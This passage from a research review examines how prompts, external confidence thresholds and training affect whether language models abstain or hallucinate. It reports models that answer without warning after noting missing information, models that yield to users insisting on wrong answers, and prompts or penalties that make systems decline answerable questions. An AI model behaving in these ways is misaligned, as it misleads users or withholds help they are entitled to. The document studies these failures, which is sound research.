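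Across models and datasets, recall ranged from nearly perfect on Known Unknowns, a set of questions about future events and unsolved problems, to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions with the patient's details removed. No model was best on every dataset. Model size made little difference to recall, which averaged 66% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 68% with 405 billion.

How often the model abstained varied widely by subject, even when the questions had the same defect. The researchers took exam questions and deleted everything before the final sentence. Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 91% of the resulting school mathematics problems, 70% of the more advanced mathematics questions, 53% of the graduate science questions and 38% of the history questions. The format may account for part of this, because a list of options encourages a model to pick one. The school problems ask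 for a free answer, while the science and advanced mathematics sets offer options, as MediQ does.

Llama 3.1 8B itself judged whether each reply was an abstention. It agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample and found 83% of the abstentions that people marked. Its prompt also indicated whether the question called for abstention, which could bias its judgments. These errors matter for small differences between models but cannot explain a range from almost 0% to almost 100%.

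### Why reasoning models did worse

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models were better at answering but much worse at abstaining.

| Model | Average accuracy | Average recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| The same model after reasoning training (DeepSeek R1 Distill) | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
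| The same model after reasoning training (s1.1) | 80% | 43% |

The drops are 20 and 28 percentage points, which average to the 24% in the paper's abstract. The weakness also appeared in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training emphasizes. When the researchers let s1.1 reason for longer, its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. OpenAI's o1 had an average recall of 66%, so the problem does not affect all reasoning models equally.

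In one transcript, s1.1 had to work out how fast the top of a sliding ladder moves when it is three meters above the ground, without being given the ladder's length or the speed of its base. It wrote several times in its reasoning that the problem did not specify the length. It then tried five meters, six meters and several other lengths, worked backwards from the answer options, and answered 6√2 without warning that information was missing. The model had already identified the missing length, so better recognition of missing information would not have been enough. In general, these models' reasoning contained many more expressions of doubt than their final answers.

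### A system prompt that lists the cases

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested one long system prompt on all the datasets. It instructed the model to say "I don't know" when there was too little evidence for a definite answer, and to ask for clarification instead of answering when a question was nonsensical, underspecified or based on a wrong assumption. The prompt also gave the model's knowledge cutoff date, ruled out personal opinions, and instructed the model to pick from a list of options only if the question supplied enough information.

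The prompt raised recall for both ordinary and reasoning models without making them much more likely to abstain on answerable questions. The paper plots the gains but doesn't state their size. It describes the prompt as useful in practice but unlikely to fix the underlying failure to reason about uncertainty.

The prompt helps the model recognize cases that it describes, which is encouraging for developers who can foresee what users will ask. But the result is weaker evidence about new kinds of question than it looks, because the prompt names nearly every scenario in the benchmark. A stricter test would leave one scenario out of the prompt and check whether the model still abstained there more often than before.

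The largest commercial models in this comparison, GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all have successors. Tests of newer models on other questions show that the problem lasted until at least late 2025. For example, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined few of the unanswerable exam and document questions until the prompt told them to abstain. Newer models can also abstain when they should answer, as the logic problems with an "Unknown" option showed.

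### Robots that answer questions about a home

In embodied question answering, a more unusual setting, a real or simulated robot looks around a building and answers questions about it. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, asked 50 people to watch videos of indoor scenes and write questions for such a robot. Of the 500 questions collected, 32.4% were ambiguous or lacked the context needed for an answer. A robot in this setting would therefore often need to abstain, at least when people write questions on request.

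They then built a test with 1,636 questions on which the robot should abstain and 1,636 that it can answer. The table shows how often two commercial models and a group of people abstained when they should have.

| Why the robot cannot answer | Example | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The description fits several objects | What is on the white cabinet? (There are several.) | 4% | 4% | 89% |
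| The video does not contain the information | Who put the vase on the table? | 52% | 86% | 99% |
| The robot would have to touch something | What is inside the box? | 25% | 61% | 99% |
| The question assumes something false | What is the teddy bear on the bed made of? (There is no bear.) | 13% | 40% | 94% |
| The answer is a matter of taste | Is the painting beautiful? | 13% | 15% | 75% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the models overall, with a recall of 43%, compared with 91% for people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained on only 1%. That figure is weak evidence of what an instruction could achieve, because a prompt changed the same model's behavior so much on the exam questions.

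The differences between rows matter more for whether an instruction keeps working on new kinds of question. Gemini nearly always detected when the video lacked the information, but almost never when a description fitted several objects. A developer who tested only the first kind of question would wrongly conclude that the model abstains when it should.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues tested two added prompts about abstaining, one coarse and one fine-grained, on two systems. Qwen2.5-VL 7B, an open model, worked from recorded video, while HM-EQA explored the building before answering. Half the questions in the set are unanswerable and half are answerable, so the precision they report (the share of abstentions that were appropriate) also shows how often each system declined a question it could have answered.

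| System | Added prompt | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | None | 29% | 9% | 20 points |
| | Coarse | 76% | 58% | 18 points |
| | Fine-grained | 62% | 41% | 21 points |
| HM-EQA | None | 27% | 21% | 7 points |
| | Coarse | 82% | 65% | 17 points |
| | Fine-grained | 99% | 100% | −1 point |

Both prompts made Qwen abstain far more often but no better at telling the two kinds of question apart. Its score for correct answers fell from 63% to 46% under the coarse prompt. With HM-EQA, the coarse prompt helped somewhat, but the fine-grained one made the system decline practically everything, so its near-perfect recall was misleading.

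This experiment covered only one domain, household scenes, so it cannot show whether an instruction carries over from text to robots. Even within that domain, the prompt that was slightly better for one system was useless for another. The two systems differ in design and in whether they explore, and either difference could explain this result.

Reasoning did not help here either. The version of Qwen3-VL 32B that reasons before answering had a recall of 22%, compared with 31% for the ordinary version. For Gemini 2.5 Pro the difference was only one point.

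A robot that fails to recognize a bad question also wastes effort. When the researchers gave another exploring agent ambiguous versions of its questions, it reached the right place 61% of the time instead of 77% and processed an average of 51 images per question instead of 36. An instruction that takes effect only when the robot replies would come too late to prevent this wasted effort.

### Medicine and law

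In medicine, the near-zero recall on MediQ shows how badly models can do without a suitable instruction. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an experiment led by Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, and published in *Communications Medicine* in September 2026. The researchers gave 20 models prepared clinical instructions, with and without a brief safety reminder. With the reminder, potentially harmful choices fell from 16.6% to 10.1%, and 19 of the 20 models made fewer of them. This gives some idea of what a short prompt can change, though the experiment did not measure hallucination.

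Harmful choices fell by almost 40% across many models, which is good evidence that a reminder can influence clinical decisions, though about three in five of those choices remained. This is only indirect evidence about false statements, because a model can make a dangerous choice with every fact right, or invent a harmless detail of the patient's history. The test also used only clinical cases, so the consistency across models doesn't show whether the same words would work in another field.

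Legal questions are a particularly good example of why an instruction is needed. Zong and colleagues open their paper with someone who has had an accident and wants to know how long they have to file a claim. But neither their experiments nor AbstentionBench includes a legal dataset, so neither prompt has been shown to work for a legal chatbot.

The deadline may depend on where the accident happened and what kind of claim it is, so the model can fail because it doesn't know the rule or because it doesn't notice that the user left out the place. Permission to say "I don't know" addresses the first problem but helps less with the second, where the useful reply is to ask where the accident happened. The embodied results suggest that success with one of these problems doesn't reliably predict success with the other.

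### Whether errors look alike inside the model

An instruction would carry over to new subjects more easily if a model had one internal sign of error that worked for all of them. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) looked for such a sign in five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. A neuron is a unit of the network that becomes more or less active as the model processes text. Earlier research had found that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons were enough to predict its hallucinations on general-knowledge questions.

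Vaddi and Vaddi used 1,000 questions from each of six domains: general knowledge, case law, financial news, school science, moral judgment and security flaws in code. For each domain, they trained a simple classifier that used the activity of a few neurons to predict whether the model's answer was wrong. They then tested each classifier on all six domains.

The classifiers' average score for telling wrong answers from right ones was 0.783 in their own domain and 0.563 in the others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score dropped sharply in all five models. The drop was smaller between law and science, whose classifiers scored about 0.70 and 0.72 on each other's domain. Some classifiers scored well below 0.5 in a new domain. In one model, the code classifier scored 0.21 on moral judgment, which means it tended to flag right answers as wrong.

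This is fairly strong evidence that a detector of this kind needs retraining for each subject, but weaker evidence that hallucination itself works differently in each. The study counts every wrong answer as a hallucination, including a misjudged moral question or a mislabelled piece of financial news. The tasks also differ in format. If a model tends to err by giving the same label too often, a classifier can do well just by detecting that label, but that method would be useless on a task with other labels. Some test sets were also small, with as few as 26 answers.

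The choice of neurons varied even within one domain. When the researchers retrained a classifier from a different random starting point, the two versions shared on average 47% of all the neurons that either one used. Two domains could therefore yield different neurons even if they shared much of the underlying signal.

The experiment did not test any instruction against hallucination. The neurons predict errors but do not appear to control them, since switching them off changed the rate of wrong answers by about 0.2 percentage points, which is within the range of chance. An instruction might work through some other signal, such as the probability the model assigns to its answer. But the result gives reason to doubt that a sign of error found on trivia questions will be equally informative about a contract or a piece of code, at least in models of this size.

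## The same instruction on another model or beside other instructions

The same instruction can also give different results on different models, even when the questions stay the same. The difference was large for the plainest prompt that Zong and colleagues tested, which had no threshold, points or norms. It asked the model to answer the question and added "If you truly don't know, first say 'I don't know.'" They ran it on three models with the 14,267 PopQA questions. In the table, the value before each arrow is from a prompt that only asked for an answer, and the value after it is from the prompt with this sentence.

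| Model | Coverage | False-answer rate | Would-be errors withheld | Would-be right answers withheld | Targeting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 97% → 29% | 53.3% → 22.0% | 88% | 53% | 0.35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 99.9% → 70.4% | 44.4% → 32.5% | 47% | 16% | 0.31 |
| Llama 3 8B | 96% → 0.2% | 68.3% → 12.1% | 100% | 99% | 0.01 |

Llama has the lowest false-answer rate of the three, but the result is useless because the model made few errors only by answering few questions. The published margin of error implies that it answered about 33 of the 14,267 questions and got about 4 of them wrong. Its right answers fell from roughly 4,350 without the sentence to about 29 with it. If a right answer earns one point and abstaining earns 0.75, Llama would finish about four points ahead of a program that replied "I don't know" to every question.

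GPT-5 mini and Gemini had similar targeting scores, so they were about equally good at choosing which answers to withhold, but the sentence made GPT-5 mini abstain far more often. A developer who settled on this prompt with Gemini and then moved to GPT-5 mini without editing it would unintentionally give users 165 fewer wrong answers and 249 fewer right ones per 1,000 questions. That change is an improvement only if an abstention is worth more than about 0.6 of a right answer.

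The rest of the prompt matters too. Under the full I-CALM prompt, which includes almost the same permission, Llama answered 45% of the questions instead of 0.2%, and GPT-5 mini answered 56% instead of 29%. Gemini answered about 70% either way.

On SimpleQA-Verified, the plain sentence stopped Llama from answering any questions. GPT-5 mini answered 16% of them with a targeting score of 0.10, and Gemini answered 62% with a score of 0.18. GPT-5 mini had scored slightly higher than Gemini on PopQA, so the ranking of two models under the same prompt can depend on the questions.

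A weak model may ignore such an instruction or apply it to everything, and its size does not predict which. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested an instruction to abstain on TruthfulQA questions with no supporting text, where the paper treats abstention as the right response. The instruction worked every time on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini but only 62% of the time on the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. In the paper's main test, the two newer models also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. As with the threshold prompt that worked on GPT-4o and failed on Gemma, the effect depends on the combination of prompt and model.

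### When the provider replaces the model

Developers often have to change models. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) puts the cycle for commercial models at roughly 12 months and notes that it is hard to judge a new model fairly on a prompt written for the old one. Among open-source applications, *When the Model Retires* (2026) found that four in five moves away from a retired model came only after that model had stopped responding, and that the failures were often silent. A change in how often a model abstains would be harder to notice than most failures, because software can detect that a model no longer responds, but a new model that guesses more often still returns ordinary-looking answers.

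Xu and Wu (2026) provide the best evidence on what changes in a model upgrade, in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*. They studied three upgrades in OpenAI's sequence from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, using 900 test items on graduate-level knowledge, olympiad mathematics and following instructions. They ran every item 50 times on each model to separate real changes from random variation. All nine combinations of upgrade and test showed both reliable gains and reliable losses on individual items. Where the average score rose, by as much as 7.3 percentage points, the newer model still did reliably worse on up to 8.3% of the items, and where the average fell, it did reliably better on up to 10.7%.

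The prompt can affect how many cases a model newly gets wrong after an upgrade. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested the same prompts on older and newer versions of six model families, which judged how relevant a text is to a search query. With one prompt, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite did better overall than version 3.1 but misjudged 5.7% of the cases that the older model had got right. A second prompt, built around a detailed rubric, led to many more such errors in nearly every family.

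Neither study moved an instruction against hallucination from one model to another, so neither directly measured how much abstention changes in an upgrade. As with rewording, a stable average is weak evidence that behavior hasn't changed, because coverage could stay at 60% while the new model answers questions the old one declined and declines questions the old one answered correctly.

Many reasoning models let the developer choose how much they reason before answering, and changing this setting can have a similar effect to changing the model. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that on SimpleQA, more reasoning led gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to attempt questions it had previously declined. Those questions accounted for 95% of its new hallucinations. In Grok-3 mini, by contrast, 93% of the hallucinations that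 more reasoning removed became abstentions rather than correct answers.

Some companies now expect to rewrite prompts for each new model. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how one of them, Tursio, does this. Its developers run a set of test tasks on the new model, rewrite the prompts that fail, and repeat until every task passes. They then check that the existing workload still runs properly. Tursio's first migration took a couple of months, and this routine cut the time to a couple of weeks. The routine protects an abstention instruction only if the test tasks include questions the model should decline.

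### Requests for short answers and confident users

System prompts often also ask for short answers, because these cost less and arrive sooner. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), from the AI-testing company Giskard, tested how this request affects 17 models. The questions were based on satirical articles and other unreliable sources in English, French and Spanish. One asked which country planned to deploy elite units to protect French institutions after an election. The plan was fictional, but the paper's example of a bad answer names Italy and describes a confidential agreement between the French and Italian leaders.

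Some of the prompts were neutral, such as "Your task is to answer questions asked by the user." Others asked for the answer "briefly", "in a few words" or "in a concise manner". When asked to be brief, 11 of the 17 models did significantly worse at resisting the false stories, and the largest drop was 20%. Because each kind of prompt had several wordings, this result is less likely to depend on one phrase.

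In *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, Giskard's own account of the results, Dora (2025) suggests that a model needs space to explain what is wrong with a question. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the graders also accepted a short reply saying that the model knew of no such event. In Moon's test, an instruction to be brief still roughly halved abstention, even though "I don't know" would have been short enough. Unlike Moon, the Giskard team tested brevity without any instruction against hallucination.

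Le Jeune and colleagues also varied the user's tone. They introduced false claims, such as urban legends and pseudoscience, with phrases ranging from "Could it be true that" to "I firmly believe that". Ten of the 17 models were significantly worse at rejecting the claims when the user sounded confident, by up to 15%. These were often not the models that did worse when told to answer briefly.

| | Worse with a confident user | No significant effect of a confident user |
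|---|---|---|
| **Worse with a request for brevity** | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 2, Mistral Large, Mistral Small 3.1, DeepSeek V3-0324 | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Maverick |
| **No significant effect of brevity** | GPT-4o mini, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 2.5 Max, DeepSeek V3 | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B |

All three Claude models resisted confident users but did worse when the prompt asked for short answers, so a developer who tested only with confident users would get a misleading picture. The two versions of DeepSeek V3 are in different rows, but this is weak evidence that the update caused a change, because two results can fall on opposite sides of the significance cut-off even when the true effects are similar.

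Models also differ in how closely they follow the request for brevity. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), the same instruction shortened large models' answers by 60% and small models' by 15%. The instruction may therefore interfere more with other instructions on a large model.

All the models in the first Phare test have successors, and the test included no reasoning models. Giskard's *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (2025) added reasoning models and concluded that better reasoning does not necessarily make a model safer or more robust.

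### One rule among many

A model may also fail to follow an instruction against guessing when the prompt contains many unrelated rules. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) took the system prompt of a real text-adventure game and added between 1 and 20 rules, each telling the model to output particular text under a particular condition. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek V3 and two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1. All five followed a few rules reasonably well, but their pass rates approached zero as the number of rules grew, even though the rules did not conflict, the user did not try to get the model to break them, and the prompts were not especially long.

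If a single lapse fails the whole test, part of such a decline comes simply from having more rules to break. A model that follows each rule 90% of the time, independently of the others, would follow all 20 rules only 12% of the time. So a pass rate near zero does not mean that the model ignores every rule, and it might still follow a rule against guessing while breaking others.

Mu and colleagues collected real prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store and a similar service, HuggingChat. The prompts contained 5.1 checkable rules on average, far fewer than 20, but their examples show a model dropping a rule in an ordinary prompt. In one, the system prompt limits an assistant to writing sales emails, and a user asks for an email to Apple's chief executive about cancelling a subscription. GPT-4o declined and explained what the assistant was for, while Llama 3.1 8B wrote the email.

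These if-then rules are also easier to apply than an instruction to abstain, because the model can check their conditions against the user's message but can't check its own uncertainty that way. An instruction's position also matters. Mu and colleagues found that models that follow a constraint in the user's message do not always follow it in the system prompt, so an instruction that worked in an experiment's user message may be weaker in the system prompt, where a developer would normally put it.

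### Earlier turns that raise or lower abstention

The conversation adds text that competes with the system prompt. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, collected questions that a model had answered wrongly from memory, then put the wrong answer back into the conversation. In one version, it appeared as a confident earlier reply from the model ("The answer is..."). In another, a user claimed to be certain of it and asked the model to confirm it. They also supplied passages, which in some runs contained the right answer and in others covered only related topics.

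When the passages only covered related topics, abstaining was usually the sensible response. The confident wrong reply earlier in the conversation reduced abstention by 32 percentage points for Gemma 4 31B and 7 points for gpt-oss-120b. Gemma declined 383 questions when the conversation contained no earlier answer. After the confident reply, it still declined 190 of them and repeated the wrong answer on 160.

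The insisting user had the opposite effect on two models, raising abstention by 41 points for gpt-oss and 21 points for Qwen3.5 35B. Gemma's abstention hardly changed, and Nemotron 3 Nano almost never abstained under any version.

These increases may overstate how cautious the models became. The user had asked for confirmation, and the scoring counted a reply such as "cannot be determined" as an abstention even if the model was only refusing to confirm the claim. The two versions differed in both speaker and wording, so the experiment cannot show which mattered.

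When the passages contained the right answer, abstaining was a mistake. When the user insisted on a wrong answer, gpt-oss's accuracy fell from 95% to 82% and its abstention rate rose from 0.4% to 8.3%. Nemotron's accuracy fell from 73% to 40%, mainly because it gave the user's wrong answer 49% of the time. A stronger instruction to abstain might help Nemotron here, but it would probably make gpt-oss decline even more questions it could answer.

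### Long conversations

A long conversation could undermine an instruction either because the model stops following it as the text grows, or because each new message gives the model another chance to answer a question it had correctly declined to answer.

There is some evidence that models stop following an instruction as a conversation goes on. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks a model to begin every reply with the letter "o", and the model does so in its first reply but not in its second or third. The paper's remedy is to keep standing instructions separate from the rest of the conversation. When the researchers removed that part of their system, its score for following instructions fell from 8.18 to 1.95. *DIAL* (2026) also describes models drifting from instructions that a user gives only once, and tests restating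 them in every message. The restated prompt worked best when combined with a method that steers the model internally.

The instruction about the letter "o" is easy to keep following because the model's first reply serves as a reminder. An abstention instruction may leave no such reminder. For example, if the first ten questions are easy, the model will have given only direct answers by the time it gets a hard question.

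Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) show the second problem in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*. They gave 17 models medical questions with the right answer removed, so that "None of the Above" was correct. Whenever a model chose it, they offered another wrong option in the next message and asked the model to stick or switch. In a parallel test, they challenged right answers in the same way.

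The models were less likely to choose and keep an abstention than a right answer. On real cases from medical journals, GPT-5.2 chose the right answer and kept it to the end on 76% of questions, but chose and kept "None of the Above" on 49%. The figures for GPT-4o were 53% and 19%. Some of this gap may come from wrong first responses, since the figures include those questions too. The paper reports how much each rate fell from a baseline where all the options were shown at once, but it prints identical baselines for both tests, so the size of the fall for abstentions is doubtful.

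Guo and colleagues also checked whether models switched for good reasons. After a correct abstention on the journal cases, GPT-5.2 accepted 93% of right suggestions and 20% of wrong ones, so it mostly told them apart. Qwen 3 32B accepted 47% of each. A model that accepts 20% of wrong suggestions would reject three in a row only about half the time, even if that rate stayed the same from one message to the next.

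Models can also fail when a user suggests nothing false but reveals a task over several messages. They often answer before they have the necessary information and then do not recover, according to *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025).

None of these experiments placed an instruction against hallucination at the start of a conversation and measured abstention turn by turn. They make it likely that such an instruction weakens, but don't show how quickly, or whether repeating it would stop a model from abandoning a correct "I don't know".

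## Whether training or an outside check holds up better than a prompt

Prompt fragility matters to a developer only if something else is sturdier. Two alternatives are an external threshold and further training that changes when the model abstains. Both depend less on an instruction's wording than a prompt does, but either could fail when someone adds a sentence to the prompt or when users ask about a new subject.

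### A threshold in outside software

Moon tested an external threshold on the same 12 small checkpoints and 500 questions as the prompts. It works in four steps:

1. The model answers the question under a prompt that forbids abstention.
2. In a fresh conversation, the model sees the question with its own answer and has to reply with a letter for "True" or "False". The raw score is the probability it assigns to the letter for "True", averaged over both orders of the two options.
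3. Recalibration turns the raw score into a probability of being right, using questions with known answers. For example, if the model was right on 60% of the labelled questions with a raw score of about 0.9, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.6.
4. The software releases the answer if the recalibrated score is above the threshold and withholds it otherwise.

With this method, raising the threshold can never increase coverage, but it often did when Moon put the threshold in the prompt. The table compares the external threshold with the abstention line. The points follow the scoring rule in the prompt, so always abstaining would earn 50, 75 or 90 points per 100 questions.

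| Threshold | Method | Coverage | Share of answers that were right | Points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Abstention line | 7% | 82% | 52.5 |
| | External threshold | 46% | 71% | 59.2 |
| 75% | Abstention line | 9% | 84% | 75.8 |
| | External threshold | 17% | 82% | 76.2 |
| 90% | Abstention line | 8% | 81% | 89.5 |
| | External threshold | 4% | 89% | 90.1 |

At 50%, the external threshold did better in all 12 checkpoints. Most of the gain probably came from answering more questions, because when Moon made both methods answer the same number, the self-check did not choose clearly better ones. At 75%, the methods were too close to tell apart, and at 90%, neither differed much from always abstaining.

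The method depends heavily on recalibration. When Moon compared the raw scores with the 75% threshold, the average fell to 65 points, below the 75 points for always abstaining.

Rewording an instruction cannot change this threshold, because it is a number set in the software and is not part of the model's input. Rewording the user's question or the self-check could still change the score, but Moon used only one wording of each.

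### Calibrating on one set of questions and using it on another

The recalibration labels came from the same mix of TriviaQA and PopQA questions as the test. Moon then calibrated on one dataset and tested on the other, which is closer to what happens when users ask about a new subject.

The software was calibrated on TriviaQA and then used on PopQA at a threshold of 75%. It answered 29% of the PopQA questions, and the published averages imply that only about 52% of those answers were right. It earned about 68 points per 100 questions, which is less than always abstaining would earn (75) and less than the abstention line earned (75.5).

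In the opposite direction, the external threshold was too cautious. At 75%, it allowed answers to only 11% of the TriviaQA questions, and about 89% of those answers were right. At 50%, it still scored 10 points per 100 questions above the abstention line.

This is probably because TriviaQA is easier, so an answer with the same raw score is more likely to be correct there than on PopQA. The two datasets also differ in topic, and Moon could not separate that effect from difficulty. Recalibration does not change how the self-check ranks the answers, so only the cut-off is wrong. The error is more harmful when a developer calibrates on easy questions and users ask hard ones.

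A developer who chose a prompt using the same TriviaQA labels could also choose badly. At 75%, the developer would have chosen the abstention line for 11 of the 12 checkpoints, which was a good choice for PopQA. At 50%, the developer would have chosen the plain scoring rule for 10 of the 12. The prompts chosen this way earned about 44 points per 100 questions on PopQA, compared with about 49 for the transferred threshold and 50 for always abstaining. On new questions, the external threshold was no more reliable than a prompt chosen with the same labels.

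### Training a model to follow the stated threshold

Moon also tried to train the released OLMo 3 7B to follow the threshold in the prompt. The training used 2,276 TriviaQA questions, each with four prompts: one with no rule, one with an order never to abstain, and two with the scoring rule, at thresholds of 50% and 90%. When the prompt contained a threshold, the target reply was the model's own answer if its recalibrated self-check score was above the threshold, and "I don't know" otherwise. For the other two prompts, the target was always an answer.

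The table shows coverage on 1,000 test questions, including at thresholds that did not appear in training. The external threshold used the same TriviaQA labels as training.

| Method | 30% | 50% | 60% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at 50% and 90% | 17% | 31% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| Trained at 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% | 64% | 27% | 19% | 5% | 0.1% |
| External threshold | 68% | 36% | 27% | 10% | 1% |

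When trained with two thresholds, the model answered fewer questions at 30% than at 50%, though the rule requires the opposite. Training with four thresholds corrected the order, but Moon ran that version only once and trained it on 50% more examples.

Neither trained version passed the rewording test. At a 75% threshold, putting "Keep your reply to a few words." before the question raised coverage from 1% to 93–94% in the version trained at two thresholds, and from about 6% to 93% in the version trained at four. The untrained model also answered nearly everything when given this sentence, so training gave practically no protection against it.

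Training helped with some other rewordings. With the paraphrase that allows an answer only above 75% confidence, the model trained at two thresholds answered 30% to 47% of questions, compared with 93% before training. When the prompt gave a points scheme instead of a threshold, the trained model answered 32% to 42% of questions, but it did not answer fewer as the penalty for errors grew. The training examples contained only one wording of the rule. A more varied set might have worked better, but Moon did not test that.

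The results on Qwen2.5 7B were better. At the unseen threshold of 75%, where an error loses 3 points and abstaining scores 0, its average score rose from −0.054 before training to +0.088 afterwards. The trained OLMo 3 scored only +0.004. This may be because only 3% of its training targets at the 90% threshold were answers, compared with 29% of Qwen's, so it mostly learned to abstain at that threshold. The Qwen result comes from one training run and 500 questions, and Moon reports the rewording tests only for OLMo 3.

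The trained OLMo 3 may also have learned little about its own knowledge. It chose which questions to answer no better than a version trained on labels from Qwen, which suggests that it had learned which questions are hard for models in general.

### Changing the rewards during training

Reinforced Hesitation, a method from Mohamadi and colleagues, penalizes errors during training. It modifies a common form of reinforcement learning in which a model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Normally only right answers earn points, so a wrong guess scores the same as "I don't know". Reinforced Hesitation gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. This is the penalty form of the scoring rule for prompts, with a break-even probability of λ/(1 + λ).

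The researchers trained a separate model for each penalty, starting with Qwen3 1.7B on puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. Without a penalty, about 15% of its answers were wrong. With penalties of 1 to 5, wrong answers fell to at most a few percent of all puzzles, and the models abstained far more on hard puzzles than on easy ones. With a penalty of 20, the model abstained on every puzzle.

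They also trained Qwen3.5 4B on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% of problems to 2.75%, but it also cut right answers from 88.5% to 62.9%. A penalty of 1 was a better tradeoff for most purposes, with 6.25% wrong and 87.6% right. If training otherwise left the answers unchanged, the model trained with a penalty of 1 withheld about 45% of its errors and 1% of its right answers, which gives a targeting score of 0.44.

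The medical experiment tested whether the training carries over to new questions. The researchers trained Qwen3 1.7B on MedMCQA, which has short recall questions, and also tested it on MedQA, whose questions describe a patient and are about ten times as long.

| Penalty in training | Break-even probability | MedMCQA: coverage | MedMCQA: answers right | MedQA: coverage | MedQA: answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
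| 0 | – | 100% | 50.1% | 100% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 53.8% | 59.3% | 75.6% | 56.6% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 21.1% | 75.5% | 26.0% | 72.8% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 7.3% | 87.0% | 5.6% | 85.7% |

The answers were almost as reliable on the new dataset as on the old one, and in every row with a penalty their accuracy was above the break-even probability. The model trained with a penalty of 2 had a targeting score, calculated as before, of about 0.21 on both datasets. Before this training, stating a penalty in the prompt had no such effect on the model. Raising the stated penalty from 1 to 5 lowered its abstention rate on MedMCQA from 6.6% to 5.9%.

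This is the best evidence for training, but the shift was limited. Both datasets are medical and multiple choice, and the prompt always listed "I don't know" as an option and stated the scoring rule. The experiment does not show whether the model would still abstain sensibly on legal questions, or if a developer removed the "I don't know" option or asked for brief answers. The OLMo 3 result is a good reason not to assume that it would.

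High penalties also make abstention less selective. On MedQA, the model trained with a penalty of 5 abstained on 1,229 of 1,273 questions in at least half of its attempts. The model trained without a penalty got 51% of those questions right, barely below its overall 52.5%. It got only 36% right on the questions that the model trained with a penalty of 1 abstained on, so those abstentions were much better targeted.

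A developer who wants to adjust the level of caution needs several models. A single model trained with reinforcement learning on MATH, with the penalty stated in its prompt, did not respond strongly to that number. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across penalties from 0 to 10, compared with 34 points across the separate models.

### Whether a model has to learn to abstain

Training of this kind can make a model better at both answering and abstaining. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two effects. Its alternative method trains a model only to answer correctly, scoring a right answer +1 and anything else −1, and leaves abstention to an external threshold.

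The researchers compared an external threshold on a confidence score with three ways of training a model to abstain. The score came from a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's activations whether an answer is right. Of the training methods, R-Tuning trains on examples labelled with "I don't know", TruthRL uses the same rewards as Reinforced Hesitation with a penalty of 1, and UCPO adjusts its rewards during training. The researchers tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions. For each comparison, they set the threshold so that both methods answered the same share of questions.

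| Training to abstain | Its average false-answer rate | External threshold on the original model | External threshold after accuracy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

In these tests, therefore, a low false-answer rate did not require training the model to abstain. However, the advantage over TruthRL is small and comes entirely from the reasoning model, Qwen3 8B. On the other two models, TruthRL did slightly better on average.

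TruthRL outperformed an external threshold on the original model mainly because its answers were better. About 84% of the questions TruthRL declined were ones the original model had got wrong, compared with 85% for an external threshold based on semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ.

Zhang and colleagues also found that TruthRL's coverage was hard to control. They retrained it with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, which imply break-even probabilities of 25%, 50% and 75%. In eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points. Reinforced Hesitation's coverage changed far more with the penalty, so whether a reward sets the level of caution seems to depend on the details of training. With an external threshold, the developer can adjust coverage by changing a number, without retraining the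 model.

This comparison does not show that the method carries over to new subjects, because matching coverage places the cut-off correctly on each test set. A misplaced cut-off was what went wrong when Moon moved from TriviaQA to PopQA. The probe may not transfer well either, since the error classifiers that Vaddi and Vaddi trained did little better than chance outside their own domain. Even on the same subject, training for accuracy made several confidence scores less informative on Llama 3.1 8B, so the researchers refitted the probe afterward.

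### An instruction together with a gate
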